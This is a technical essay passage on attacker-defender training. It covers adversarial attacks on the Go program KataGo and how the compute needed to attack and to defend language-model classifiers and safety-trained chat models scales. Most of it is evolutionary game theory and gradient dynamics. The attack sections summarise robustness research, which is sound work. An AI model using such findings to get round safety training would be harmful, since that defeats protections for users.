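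Lack of variety cannot be the whole explanation, though, because both fresh adversaries also won with cyclic attacks, and the victim had already trained against nine versions of that attack. The versions look nearly the same to a human, and someone who can defend against one can probably defend against them all. The victim seems to have learned separate responses to particular shapes instead of the general rule.

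KataGo's developer had suggested that the network's design might be to blame. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might evaluate a large ring incorrectly. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. A retrained cyclic adversary beat the new program in 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits.

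Having ruled out convolution as the cause, they suspect self-play. A program that only plays an opponent with its own habits may never reach the positions that would expose its mistakes. If they are right, this counts against shared-policy self-play, but they did not train a Go program from scratch in any other way. The nine rounds do not support fixed roles as a cure either, because the weakness remained even though a separate adversary attacked the victim throughout.

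The order of training also helps the attacker, because any experiment that ends on the attacker's turn will tend to make the defence look weak. The ninth adversary trained after the ninth victim had stopped, and no tenth victim trained in response. Earlier victims had quickly learned to beat the latest adversary in more than 95 per cent of games at 256 visits, so a tenth would probably have done the same.

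Releasing a model creates the same order, so the advantage also exists outside the experiment. Its size depends on what happens after release. The adversaries in Go could query the victim's network without limit, but a company that serves a model over the internet can limit queries, watch for suspicious ones and update the model. Tseng and colleagues mention defences that change while an attacker is still learning, but do not test any.

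### Signs that favour the defender

Hardening did make attacks more difficult when the victim searched heavily. At 4,096 visits, the original adversary beat the original KataGo in 97 per cent of games, while the best adversary against the ninth victim won 59 per cent. The two fresh adversaries won only 4 and 5 per cent there, and both had stopped improving. Adversaries also progressed more slowly over the early rounds. The first reached 1,024 visits in training after 238 GPU-days, whereas the fifth had reached only 32 after 862. Part of that slowdown may come from a change of settings in round 4, which made the victims stronger.

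In *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, Tseng and colleagues write that the new attacks took more compute to find than attacks on an undefended KataGo. This is true of the adversaries that won most of their games at 4,096 visits. They took between 3,671 and 7,337 GPU-days, including all the earlier training they built on, compared with 2,223 for the original adversary. An attacker who already has an older adversary needs much less compute. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network took only 293 GPU-days of further training.

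The hardening achieved little at low search. With the defender at 256 visits, the first fresh adversary was winning more than 60 per cent of games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the original KataGo. The defender can respond by searching more, but going from 512 to 4,096 visits takes about eight times as much computation on every move.

The fresh adversaries' failure at high search does not prove safety either. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked at high search. The ninth adversary shows that such a strategy also existed against the ninth victim.

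All these results date from 2024 or earlier. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger, stronger networks that KataGo's developers began releasing in May 2024. They note that ResTNet, another team's 2024 program that combines convolutional and transformer layers, was more robust but still vulnerable on some cyclic positions.

### Attack and defence compute in language models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how the compute needed for attack and for defense grows together. Most of their models were classifiers, which sort text into categories such as spam and ordinary email. Classifiers differ from chatbots, but it is clear whether an attack on one has worked, and even small models classify well. The main models, called Pythia, ranged from about 8 million to 12 billion parameters.

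The attacker was a search program that adds a short string to a text to make the model misclassify it. It did not learn from one text to the next. In each round of training, Howe and colleagues added 200 newly attacked texts to a pool and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. They then worked out how much compute an attacker needed to succeed 2 per cent of the time. The relationship is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, which corresponds to

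A = c · D^s

where A is the compute needed to attack one text, D is the compute spent on adversarial training, and c and s are constants for a model of a given size. The exponent s was below 1 at every size. If it were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent a hundred times as much would force the attacker to spend only ten times as much. When both sides double their spending, the attacks succeed more often.

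Larger models had a higher c, so the same amount of defence compute gave more protection. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more compute than defending it. But the defender uses its compute once, while the attacker uses compute on every text, so counting a thousand attacked texts instead of one would multiply c by a thousand and leave s unchanged. The exponent s is therefore better evidence than the point at which one side's compute exceeds the other's.

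The defences also generalised unevenly, as they had in Go. Training against a strong attack protected models of every size against a weaker one. When the added string moved from the end of the text to slightly earlier, large models kept most of their protection, but small ones often kept less. When it moved to the beginning, no model was reliably protected. The exponent was even less favourable to the defender when the attack was unfamiliar.

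In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed the Pythia data and found that the compute needed to bring attack success below 10 per cent grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.60 (95 per cent interval 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times as large would need about four times as much compute for defence but ten times as much for its original training, so defence would take a shrinking share of the total as models grow. The study measured resistance to one known method of attack, so the result does not cover a fresh attacker, and Canale makes no claim about current frontier models.

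Attacks that adapt to the defence are a harder test. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which such attacks had success rates above 90 per cent against 12 recent defences, although the original evaluations had reported almost no failures. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defender can be good enough without being unbeatable, provided that beating it takes more effort than it is worth to realistic attackers. They measured how much compute attacks needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests.

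Between the smallest and largest of three Qwen2.5 models, the compute required rose about twentyfold for an attack that uses the model's internal gradients, but less than threefold for a low-compute attack based on ready-made templates. Much of the twentyfold rise comes from running the largest model, which has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest. After a Qwen3 model received extra safety training, two kinds of attack succeeded less often, but the gradient-based attack's success rate rose from 36 to 67 per cent.

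## Whether two separately evolving populations settle

Tseng and colleagues saw both sides improve over nine rounds of Go without returning to old strategies, whereas exact best responders in the two-target game switch targets forever. Evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to explain animal conflicts, helps predict when each pattern will occur. It replaces the two players with two large populations and tracks how common each strategy becomes as the more successful ones spread. The same mathematics approximates a single learner that gradually raises the probabilities of its more successful actions, with those probabilities taking the place of population shares.

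### The replicator equations

The standard model is the replicator equation. Take one population whose members meet at random, and let xᵢ be the share that uses strategy i. If A is the table of payoffs, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [(Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax]

The left side is how fast strategy i's share of the population changes. (Ax)ᵢ is the average payoff to strategy i against the current population, and x·Ax is the average payoff across all members. A strategy spreads if it earns more than the average and declines if it earns less. The factor xᵢ makes growth proportional to the share already using the strategy, so a strategy that has died out cannot return.

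With two populations, as Alishah and Duarte (2014) explain in *Hamiltonian Evolutionary Games*, each side has its own equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay]

dyⱼ/dt = yⱼ [(Bx)ⱼ − y·Bx]

Here x describes the attackers, y the defenders, and A and B are their payoff tables. An attacker's payoff depends only on the defenders it meets, but it competes for its share of the population only with other attackers. Its share therefore grows when its payoff exceeds x·Ay, the average over all attackers.

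### Endless loops in the two-target game

Let p be the share of attackers that strike A and q the share of defenders that guard A. Striking A earns 3(1 − q) and striking B earns q, a difference of 3 − 4q. Guarding A instead of B saves the defender 4p − 1. The equations become

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(3 − 4q)

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(4p − 1)

Suppose each population starts evenly split between the two targets. Defenders do better guarding A because it is worth more, so q rises. Attackers also do better at A until q passes 3/4, and then they shift to B. Once fewer than a quarter of attackers strike A, the defenders shift to B too. When q falls below 3/4, the attackers start returning to A.

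Dividing one equation by the other removes time and gives the path that the populations follow:

(4p − 1)/[p(1 − p)] dp = (3 − 4q)/[q(1 − q)] dq

Integrating both sides gives

−ln p − 3 ln(1 − p) = 3 ln q + ln(1 − q) + constant

and therefore

p(1 − p)³ q³(1 − q) = constant

This product is zero when either population uses only one target, and it peaks only at the equilibrium, where p = 1/4 and q = 3/4. Its level curves are closed loops around that peak. The populations stay on the loop where they start, so they neither converge to the equilibrium nor drift away from it.

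The table shows the loop that starts with both populations evenly split. The last column gives the average payoff of an attacker who knows the current q and picks the better target.

| Turning point | Attackers striking A, % | Defenders guarding A, % | Best attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most strikes on A | 61 | 75 | 0.75 |
| Most guards at A | 25 | 96 | 0.96 |
| Fewest strikes on A | 4 | 75 | 0.75 |
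| Fewest guards at A | 25 | 39 | 1.82 |

The averages over a whole loop hide these swings. The first equation is equivalent to

d/dt ln[p/(1 − p)] = 3 − 4q

After one loop, p returns to its starting value, so 3 − 4q averages zero and q averages 3/4. By the same reasoning, p averages 1/4. The attackers' payoff averages 0.75 and their success rate averages 62.5 per cent, the same as at equilibrium.

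Neither more training nor faster learning on one side shrinks the loop. If the defenders adapt three times as fast as the attackers (the ratio La Malfa and colleagues used), the conserved quantity becomes [p(1 − p)³]³ q³(1 − q). The loop changes shape but stays closed, with the same average strategies. This assumes that strategies change continuously. Real training takes finite steps, so the loops may not close.

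### Why a mixed equilibrium cannot attract both populations

Such loops can also occur in other games, including ones that are not zero-sum. Alishah and Duarte credit Ilan Eshel and Ethan Akin with showing that two-population replicator equations preserve volume once time is rescaled. A mixed equilibrium therefore cannot attract the two populations, because a patch of starting points around it would have to shrink towards a single point.

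For two strategies per side, the argument is short. Divide both equations by p(1 − p)q(1 − q). This changes how fast the populations move but not the path they take:

rescaled change in p = (3 − 4q)/[q(1 − q)]

rescaled change in q = (4p − 1)/[p(1 − p)]

The change in p now depends only on q, and the change in q only on p. On a graph with p on the horizontal axis and q on the vertical axis, points at the same height move sideways by the same amount, and points in the same column move up or down by the same amount. These movements preserve area, just as sliding the cards in a deck changes the shape of its side but not the area. A patch of starting points can therefore stretch and bend, but its area cannot shrink.

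The argument works because neither side's payoffs depend on how common its own strategies are. It also applies to general-sum games, but it rules out attraction only to equilibria in which both sides use all their strategies. The rescaling fails at the edges of the graph, where a strategy's share reaches zero, so the populations can still settle at a corner, where each side uses a single strategy.

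In *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games*, Hofbauer (1996) compared these systems with the equations of frictionless mechanics, in which energy is conserved. According to Alishah and Duarte, the two match exactly, except for the speed of motion, in zero-sum games that have an equilibrium using every strategy. In the two-target game, the product p(1 − p)³ q³(1 − q) stays constant, as energy does in mechanics.

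In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018) measured how common best-reply cycles are in games with random payoffs. In such a cycle, players who always choose the best reply to their opponent's last move eventually return to where they began. With ten strategies per side and payoffs that were strongly but not fully opposed (a correlation of −0.7), 97.3 per cent of games had at least one such cycle.

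Pangallo and colleagues then simulated six learning rules, including fictitious play and the two-population replicator equations, in 1,000 games with 20 strategies per side. Best-reply cycles predicted fairly well how often each rule failed to converge. Fictitious play often found mixed equilibria, which the replicator equations could not find. When learning failed to converge, the strategies often moved chaotically instead of following a regular loop. They point out that real games are not random and may have structure that makes cycles rarer.

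### Selten's theorem, with or without separate populations

Biologists usually define stability as resistance to invasion. A strategy is called an evolutionarily stable strategy if no rare mutant can invade once nearly everyone uses it. Each mutant must either earn less than residents do against residents, or earn the same against residents but less than residents do against mutants.

Selten proved in *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* (1980, reprinted 1988) that in contests between distinct roles, only strict equilibria are evolutionarily stable. An equilibrium is strict if each side would do worse by changing its strategy alone. A mixed equilibrium is never strict, because every action in the mix earns the same payoff, so a player loses nothing by always choosing one of them. The theorem applies when players know their roles and never meet an opponent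 in the same role, which is true of an attacker and a defender.

*Evolution and the Theory of Games* (Geritz, 2011) gives a short proof that an equilibrium must be strict to be stable when every member of one population can play both roles. If the equilibrium is not strict, some mutant that differs from the residents in only one role, say defending, earns as much as they do against residents. For the equilibrium to be stable, residents would then have to earn more than the mutant against other mutants. But defenders only face attackers, and mutants attack the same way residents do, so mutants and residents always earn the same and selection never removes the mutant.

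In the two-target game, a mutant defender that always guards A loses 0.75 on average against equilibrium attackers, the same as every other defender. Such mutants can become common by chance, and attackers then gain by switching to B. The game has no strict equilibrium, so it has no evolutionarily stable strategy.

The same is true of the extension in *Strictness and Evolutionary Stability* (Balkenborg, 1994), which covers sets of equilibria instead of single ones. In a strict equilibrium set, a player who switches to another best response always reaches an equilibrium in the set. The two-target game has no such set, because the players are no longer in equilibrium if the defender switches to "always guard A".

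The proof does not require separate populations, since each member of Geritz's population carries a plan for both roles, much like a shared policy that reads its role from the prompt. The coin-toss version of the two-target game shows the consequence. Write a, b, c and d for the shares of the population using the plans A/A, A/B, B/A and B/B, where the first letter is the target to strike and the second the target to guard. Under the one-population equation,

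a³ b c⁹ d³ = constant

This quantity also peaks at equilibrium, so a population that starts anywhere else can never settle there. Putting both roles in one population does not by itself stop the cycling. A shared neural network may behave differently, because updating it for one role can change how it plays the other, whereas the replicator equation treats every plan as a separate type.

### When separate roles change the outcome

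Separation can change the result completely in a general-sum game. In Hawk-Dove, two animals compete for a prize. A hawk fights for it, and a dove gives way to a hawk but shares with another dove. Two hawks are equally likely to win the prize or pay the cost of injury. With a prize of 2 and a cost of 4, the row player's payoffs are:

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 2 |
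| **Dove** | 0 | 1 |

In one population with a share x of hawks, hawks earn 2 − 3x and doves earn 1 − x. The replicator equation is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x)

Hawks do better than doves when hawks are rare and worse when they are common. The population settles at half hawks, with an average payoff of 0.5.

Now let members of one population meet only members of another, with shares x and y of hawks:

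dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x)

More hawks in the first population make it less profitable to be a hawk in the second. As the second population turns to doves, being a hawk in the first pays even better. Subtracting the two equations in logarithmic form shows that any initial difference grows:

d/dt {ln[x/(1 − x)] − ln[y/(1 − y)]} = 2(x − y)

If one population starts with 51 per cent hawks and the other with 49, the first ends up all hawks and the second all doves. The hawks earn 2 and the doves earn nothing. The populations reach the even split only if they start with exactly equal shares.

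This lopsided outcome is stable because the equilibrium is strict. A lone dove among the hawks would earn 1 instead of 2, and a lone hawk among the doves would earn −1 instead of 0. But the example does not carry over directly to a zero-sum contest between attacker and defender, because Hawk-Dove is general-sum. Two fighting hawks lose 2 between them, while any other pair gains 2. Separating the populations prevents fights and doubles the average total from 1 to 2, although one side gets all of it. In a zero-sum game the total cannot grow, and the value of the game fixes what each side earns at equilibrium. Hawk-Dove is more relevant to general-sum training, such as the methods of Paulus and colleagues or CoER, where the starting point could determine which of several equilibria is reached.

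Separate populations are not essential in Hawk-Dove either. Geritz describes a single population whose animals contest territories, sometimes as owners and sometimes as intruders. When injury costs more than the prize, "fight as owner, yield as intruder" is evolutionarily stable, and so is the reverse. As an example of the reverse, Geritz cites a social spider in which an owner that meets an intruder runs off and displaces another owner, although conventions that favour owners are much more common in nature. An animal that is equally likely to be owner or intruder receives an average payoff of 1 under either convention, twice what it earns without roles.

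Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, argued that animals would usually use a difference between them to settle a contest without a fight, even if the difference did not affect anyone's payoffs. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* relates these conventions to correlated equilibrium, in which players follow an outside signal because none of them gains by ignoring it. In Hawk-Dove, the signal is each player's role.

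Real differences in strength don't always determine who yields. With a prize of 2 and a cost of 4, Geritz's conditions allow a stable convention in which the stronger animal gives way, as long as it would win fewer than two thirds of fights. Above two thirds, the stronger animal gains by fighting even a hawk, so the convention is no longer stable.

Conventions may also fail when the same individuals always lose. Alan Grafen, a biologist at Oxford, argued that such individuals have no incentive to respect a convention if reproductive success depends largely on winning contests. An animal that will never breed without a territory has little to lose by fighting for one, so an injury cost of 4 overstates its loss. This objection is more serious when roles are fixed than when animals are sometimes owners and sometimes intruders.

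### What one-population games reveal about two

Hawk-Dove shows that a one-population analysis can give the wrong prediction for two populations. Tuyls and colleagues identified what we can still learn from such an analysis. They split a game with two roles into two symmetric games, which they call counterparts. In each, a single population plays against itself, using the attackers' payoff table in one game and the defenders' table in the other. Neither game is shared-policy self-play, because no player switches between attacking and defending.

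When the attacker and defender use the same numbered strategies in an equilibrium, for example the first and second on each side, Tuyls and colleagues proved that the defender's mix is an equilibrium of the game built from the attackers' payoff table, and the attacker's mix is an equilibrium of the game built from the defenders' table. Conversely, equilibria of these two games that use the same numbered strategies combine into an equilibrium of the original game. Each side's mix is paired with the other side's table because the defender's mix makes the attacker indifferent between targets, which depends on the attacker's payoffs.

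For the two-target game, the counterparts give these equations:

attackers' table: dq/dt = q(1 − q)(3 − 4q)

defenders' table: dp/dt = p(1 − p)(4p − 1)

The counterpart populations have equilibria at q = 3/4 and p = 1/4, as they should. The first counterpart moves towards its equilibrium and the second moves away from its own, while the real populations circle around theirs. In Hawk-Dove, both counterparts settle at half hawks, but two separate populations move away from that point.

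Tuyls and colleagues found a similar contrast in a small poker game. They used PSRO to produce three strategies for each player and then analysed the payoff table. One counterpart game had an equilibrium that attracted the whole population, but the matching equilibrium in the other was unstable. Combining the two equilibria correctly gave the equilibrium of the table, but neither counterpart game could be used to determine whether two learners would reach it.

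The method locates equilibria correctly because a player has no reason to change strategy when its opponent is already at equilibrium. Tuyls and colleagues acknowledge that their decomposition is not valid away from equilibrium. There, each side's changes alter the other's payoffs, and the separate games omit this effect. Strict equilibria are an exception, since a pair of strategies that is strict in both counterpart games is also stable in the original game.

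Finding every equilibrium may require relabelling one side's strategies. In Hawk-Dove, one equilibrium has all hawks on one side and all doves on the other. The two sides play strategies with different numbers, so the method misses this equilibrium until the labels change.

### Different update rules and finite populations

Whether the two-target populations settle depends on how payoffs translate into growth. The adjusted replicator equation divides each population's rate of change by its average payoff plus a constant. Write u for the attackers' average payoff and b for the constant:

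dp/dt = p(1 − p)(3 − 4q)/(b + u)

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(4p − 1)/(b − u)

The constant represents reproductive success from sources other than the game, and it must exceed 3 here to keep both denominators positive. The side that is doing worse has the smaller denominator, so it adapts faster. That is enough to turn the loops into inward spirals. The quantity

[p(1 − p)³]^(b + 0.75) · [q³(1 − q)]^(b − 0.75)

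grows at a relative rate of 8b(u − 0.75)²/(b² − u²), which is never negative. Its peak is at the equilibrium, and both populations converge there.

In *Drift reversal in asymmetric coevolutionary conflicts*, Claussen (2007) studied matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. The two populations cycle in closed loops under the ordinary equation and converge to an equilibrium under the adjusted one. Claussen then examined finite populations, in which chance also affects which strategies spread.

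The results depend on how individuals reproduce or copy each other. In the Moran process, an individual reproduces in proportion to its payoff relative to the population average. In local updating, an individual compares its payoff with one other individual's and is more likely to change strategy when the difference is larger. *Discrete stochastic processes, replicator and Fokker-Planck equations of coevolutionary dynamics* (Claussen, 2008) shows that in very large populations the Moran process leads to the adjusted replicator equation and linear local updating leads to the ordinary one.

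With 10,000 individuals in each population, the Moran process moved towards the equilibrium. With 50, random fluctuations overcame this attraction, and one strategy died out after a few generations. Claussen calls this change from inward to outward movement drift reversal. Local updating and a version of the Moran process that subtracted the average payoff instead of dividing by it showed no reversal, because neither was drawn towards the equilibrium in the first place. Even the large Moran populations would eventually lose a strategy, but only after a long time near the equilibrium.

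When a strategy dies out, a cycle can end in a lopsided outcome. If "guard B" disappeared from the two-target game, every defender would guard A and the attackers would all move to B, earning 1 per round. If "guard A" disappeared instead, the attackers would all move to A and earn 3. If the attackers lost either of their strategies, the defenders would all guard the target still under attack and the attackers would earn nothing. These outcomes last only until a mutation brings back the missing strategy.

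### Predators and prey

Predator-prey models include population sizes, which the replicator equations leave out. Successful predators reduce the number of prey and may then starve, so both populations can rise and fall even if neither species evolves. Evolution can dampen or strengthen these swings.

In *Evolution towards oscillation or stability in a predator–prey system*, Mougi and Iwasa (2010) modelled a predator and its prey, with both species evolving. They found that a stable equilibrium or small oscillations were likely when the prey's defence was effective compared with the predator's ability to attack. Large oscillations were associated with a predator whose attack was effective compared with the prey's defence. At a stable equilibrium in such a model, population sizes stay constant, but predators may still be catching prey at a steady rate.

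Costs also matter, because an animal that invests in attack or defence usually gives up something else. In *Disentangling eco-evolutionary dynamics of predator-prey coevolution*, the relative cost of attack and defence affected the outcome most. The predator died out if attack was much more costly than defence. If both were very costly, the two species coexisted at a stable equilibrium. If attack was slightly less costly than defence, the populations typically cycled, with predator numbers rising as prey numbers fell. If defence was clearly more costly, the prey invested little in it, and the cycles were smaller and followed a different pattern.

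The speed of adaptation also matters here, unlike in the two-target loops. According to *Adaptive predator-prey dynamics*, a Kyushu University summary, when predators take a long time to handle each catch and the environment supports few prey, a stable equilibrium is more likely if the predator evolves faster than the prey. These results do not transfer directly to training two models, since a defender's losses do not reduce the number of defenders. But they show that even a clear conflict between attackers and defenders can settle if each side's success has other consequences.

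### Treating an oscillation as the equilibrium

If populations keep oscillating, the oscillation itself might count as the stable outcome. *Oscillatory equilibrium in asymmetric evolutionary games* (Dubey, Chakraborty and Chakraborty, 2024) extends evolutionary stability to such oscillations. It uses a replicator equation that updates the populations once per generation, so an oscillation is a repeating sequence of population states.

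Dubey and colleagues test for stability by comparing the sequence with nearby alternatives. The test multiplies each payoff by the probability that two randomly chosen members of the population are of different types, which gives more weight to mixed populations. A sequence that passes is called a two-species heterogeneity stable orbit. They also propose a definition based on relative entropy, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and relate the two definitions.

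The proposal does not cover the two-target game because it requires interactions within each population as well as between them. Dubey and colleagues say that Selten's definition would be inappropriate for an oscillation in a game with purely opposing roles, because an oscillation must pass through mixed states, which his definition excludes. The two-target loops also don't attract nearby populations. A small disturbance moves the two sides to a neighbouring loop, where they stay, so no particular loop is a natural candidate for the equilibrium.

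Interactions within one role can, however, remove the oscillation. Tan and colleagues penalise an attacker for repeating its earlier successes, which makes an attack less rewarding as it becomes more common. For a simple version of this in the two-target game, subtract p from the payoff of striking A and 1 − p from the payoff of striking B. The attackers' equation becomes

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(4 − 4q − 2p)

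The attackers' payoffs now depend on their own population, so the volume argument no longer applies, and both populations spiral in to a stable point. The attackers still strike A a quarter of the time, but the defenders guard A 7/8 of the time instead of 3/4. A new attacker without the penalty could earn 0.875 by striking B, compared with 0.75 at the original equilibrium. A smaller penalty brings the defenders closer to the original equilibrium, but the populations take longer to settle.

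## Whether gradient-trained attackers and defenders settle

Under the replicator equations, strategies change continuously, and in the two-target game they follow closed loops. Neural networks learn in finite steps, each moving the weights a short distance along the gradient, the direction that increases a player's reward fastest. Finite steps can turn a closed loop into a spiral, and the kind of step determines whether the spiral runs outward or inward.

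### Five kinds of step

Let x be the probability that the attacker strikes A minus its equilibrium value of 1/4, and let y be the probability that the defender guards A minus its equilibrium value of 3/4. The attacker's average payoff is then

0.75 − 4xy

The attacker gains when xy falls and the defender gains when it rises. The constants do not change the shape of the path, so we can drop them and study the game in which x minimises xy and y maximises it. Its equilibrium is x = y = 0.

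Suppose both sides step at the same moment, with step size η:

new x = x − ηy

new y = y + ηx

Squaring and adding these gives

(new x)² + (new y)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

Every step therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²). At η = 0.1 the distance grows by half a per cent per step and reaches 1.64 times its starting value after 100 steps. Smaller steps slow this growth but do not stop it, and at η = 0.01 the same increase takes about 10,000 steps.

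Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so the spiral in the two-target game eventually reaches an edge of that range. With small steps, the two sides then keep circling about 1/4 away from equilibrium, and the defender's probability of guarding A varies between 1/2 and 1. An attacker who arrived at the worst moment for the defender would earn 1.5 per round, twice the value of the game.

If the sides take turns, the defender responds to the attacker's new strategy instead of the old one. The quantity x² + y² − ηxy then stays constant, so the path is an ellipse. At η = 0.1, the distance from equilibrium varies by about 5 per cent over each circuit but has no long-run trend. MAGIC's training alternates in blocks of 15 steps. In this game, 15 steps against a frozen opponent equal one step 15 times as long, which stretches the ellipse. At η = 0.1, its farthest point would be 2.6 times as far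 from equilibrium as its nearest.

With three other kinds of step, the strategies spiral inward. In an optimistic step, each side assumes the opponent's last change will repeat, so it computes its gradient using twice the opponent's current strategy minus the previous one. In an extragradient step, both sides take a trial step, measure the gradient there, and then use that gradient to step from where they started. In a proximal step, each side's new strategy responds to the other's new strategy, so the algorithm must solve for both at once. In the table, each method starts at a distance of 1 with η = 0.1.

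| Kind of step | Distance multiplied per step by | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | √(1 + η²) | 1.64 |
| Alternating | No lasting change | About 1 |
| Optimistic | √[(1 + √(1 − 4η²))/2] in the long run | 0.61 |
| Extragradient | √(1 − η² + η⁴) | 0.61 |
| Proximal | 1/√(1 + η²) | 0.61 |

These results are exact for xy, but the theory is much weaker for games that unfold over several moves. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, examined the extragradient method in one of the simplest such games, where a round repeats until it stops at random. The usual condition for proving convergence fails in this game. The method still converged in their experiments, in one case slowly and with oscillations, but they left open whether it always does.

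In *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020) used a related method that trains several pairs of agents at once, each agent against the current opponent that does best against it. In matching pennies, training against only the latest opponent circled the equilibrium. They proved that a version of their method approaches an approximate equilibrium when the payoff, like xy, is convex in one player's strategy and concave in the other's. They note that neural networks may not meet this condition.

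### Pulling both sides towards a reference

Another remedy keeps the simultaneous steps and changes the payoffs. Choose a reference strategy for each side, and charge each side α/2 times its squared distance from that reference. Adding such a penalty is a form of regularisation. The game then has a new resting point, and each step multiplies the distance from it by

√[(1 − ηα)² + η²]

With η and α both at 0.1, the distance again falls to 0.61 of its starting value after 100 steps. The current strategies converge, so averaging over training is unnecessary. The step size must stay below 2α/(1 + α²). With a penalty of α = 0.05, a step size of 0.1 is slightly above this limit, and the strategies spiral outward.

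The drawback is bias, because the resting point is not the equilibrium of the original game. It is α/√(1 + α²) times as far from that equilibrium as the reference is, or about a tenth as far when α is 0.1. Doubling α reduces the remaining distance after 100 steps to 0.22 but also doubles the bias.

Magnetic mirror descent, which Samuel Sokota and colleagues published in 2023, applies this idea to probabilities. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, give its update rule. The new policy is the π that maximises

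average of q(a) − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, πₜ)

Here q(a) is the value of action a, πₜ is the current policy, ρ is the reference policy or "magnet", and KL is relative entropy. The first term favours successful actions, the second keeps the policy near the magnet, and the third limits the size of the update. Solving the maximisation gives

new probability of a ∝ [πₜ(a) · ρ(a)^(αη) · e^(ηq(a))]^(1/(1 + αη))

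In the two-target game, with α = 0.1 and a magnet that gives each target equal probability, the attacker strikes A 28 per cent of the time at the resting point and the defender guards A 77 per cent of the time. A new attacker could earn 0.77 by always striking B, so the bias increases the defender's loss by about 0.02 per round.

Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), the method behind a 2022 program for the board game Stratego, reduces the bias by moving the reference. The players learn until they approach the resting point, that point becomes the next reference, and the process repeats. In the game xy with α = 0.1, each change of reference cuts the remaining error about tenfold.

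Self-RedTeam's penalty for drifting from the original model has a similar form to the magnet term, with the original model as the magnet. This penalty could dampen cycling, but it also pulls the defender back towards the original model, which most of the disguised attacks had succeeded against.

### Measuring plain self-play exactly

Researchers have often assumed that ordinary reinforcement learning fails in games of imperfect information if a model plays against itself, so they built neural-network versions of fictitious play, double oracle and counterfactual regret minimisation, which tracks how much better each available action would have done at every decision point. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that ordinary methods would do just as well with suitable settings, because they already contain rough equivalents of the three terms in magnetic mirror descent.

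To test this, they wrote software that computes exact best responses in five games: a version of liar's dice, two versions of noughts and crosses, and two of the connection game Hex. In the noughts and crosses and Hex games, players cannot see each other's moves, and in the "abrupt" versions, a player who picks an occupied cell loses the turn. The five games have between 6 million and 27 million information states, the distinct situations that a player can tell apart. Leduc hold'em, the small poker game that earlier studies commonly used, has 936.

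Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms. Three were general-purpose policy-gradient methods: magnetic mirror descent, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and phasic policy gradient. The others were R-NaD, neural fictitious self-play, PSRO and the regret-minimisation method ESCHER. For every algorithm and game, they tried 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds each, then reran the best five with ten new seeds to reduce the influence of lucky first runs. Each of the 7,000 runs lasted 10 million steps, and the experiment took more than 345,000 processor-hours.

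The three policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall and were roughly equal. Neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD matched or came close to them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was not competitive in any game. PSRO did poorly almost everywhere, although some of its runs found an equilibrium in the ordinary version of hidden-move Hex.

On the scale Rudolph and colleagues use, an exploitability of 1 means a best-responding opponent wins every game. In all four board games, PSRO's median result across the 50 combinations was between 0.98 and 1. Even the best tenth reached only about 0.72 to 0.80 or lower. Training each new policy up to 20 times as much made the results worse, probably because fewer policies then fit into the 10 million steps.

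The next table shows each game's value to the player who moves first, and magnetic mirror descent's average result against four other methods, with each side moving first half the time. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

| Game | Value to first player | Against PPO | Against neural fictitious self-play | Against ESCHER | Against PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
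| Hidden-move Hex | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Hidden-move Hex, abrupt | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Hidden-move noughts and crosses | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Hidden-move noughts and crosses, abrupt | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

The value column also shows how lopsided an equilibrium can be. In ordinary hidden-move Hex on this small board, the first player has a fixed plan that always wins, so the second player loses every game at equilibrium.

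The results also suggest why self-play had a bad reputation. Policy-gradient methods usually include an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping choices random, which acts much like a magnet that gives every action the same probability. Exploitability, averaged over the three methods and five games, was lowest when the weight on this bonus was between 0.05 and 0.2. The default weights for PPO in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Self-play may well fail with those defaults, but that would not show that it needs a population of past opponents or a record of regrets.

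Rudolph and colleagues also ran exact versions of the older algorithms, without neural networks, for 512 iterations. A form of counterfactual regret minimisation reduced exploitability to about 0.001 or less in all four board games. With fictitious play, exploitability was still between 0.10 and 0.29 in three of them. The difficulty for regret minimisation seems to lie in adapting it to neural networks, whereas fictitious play was slow even without them.

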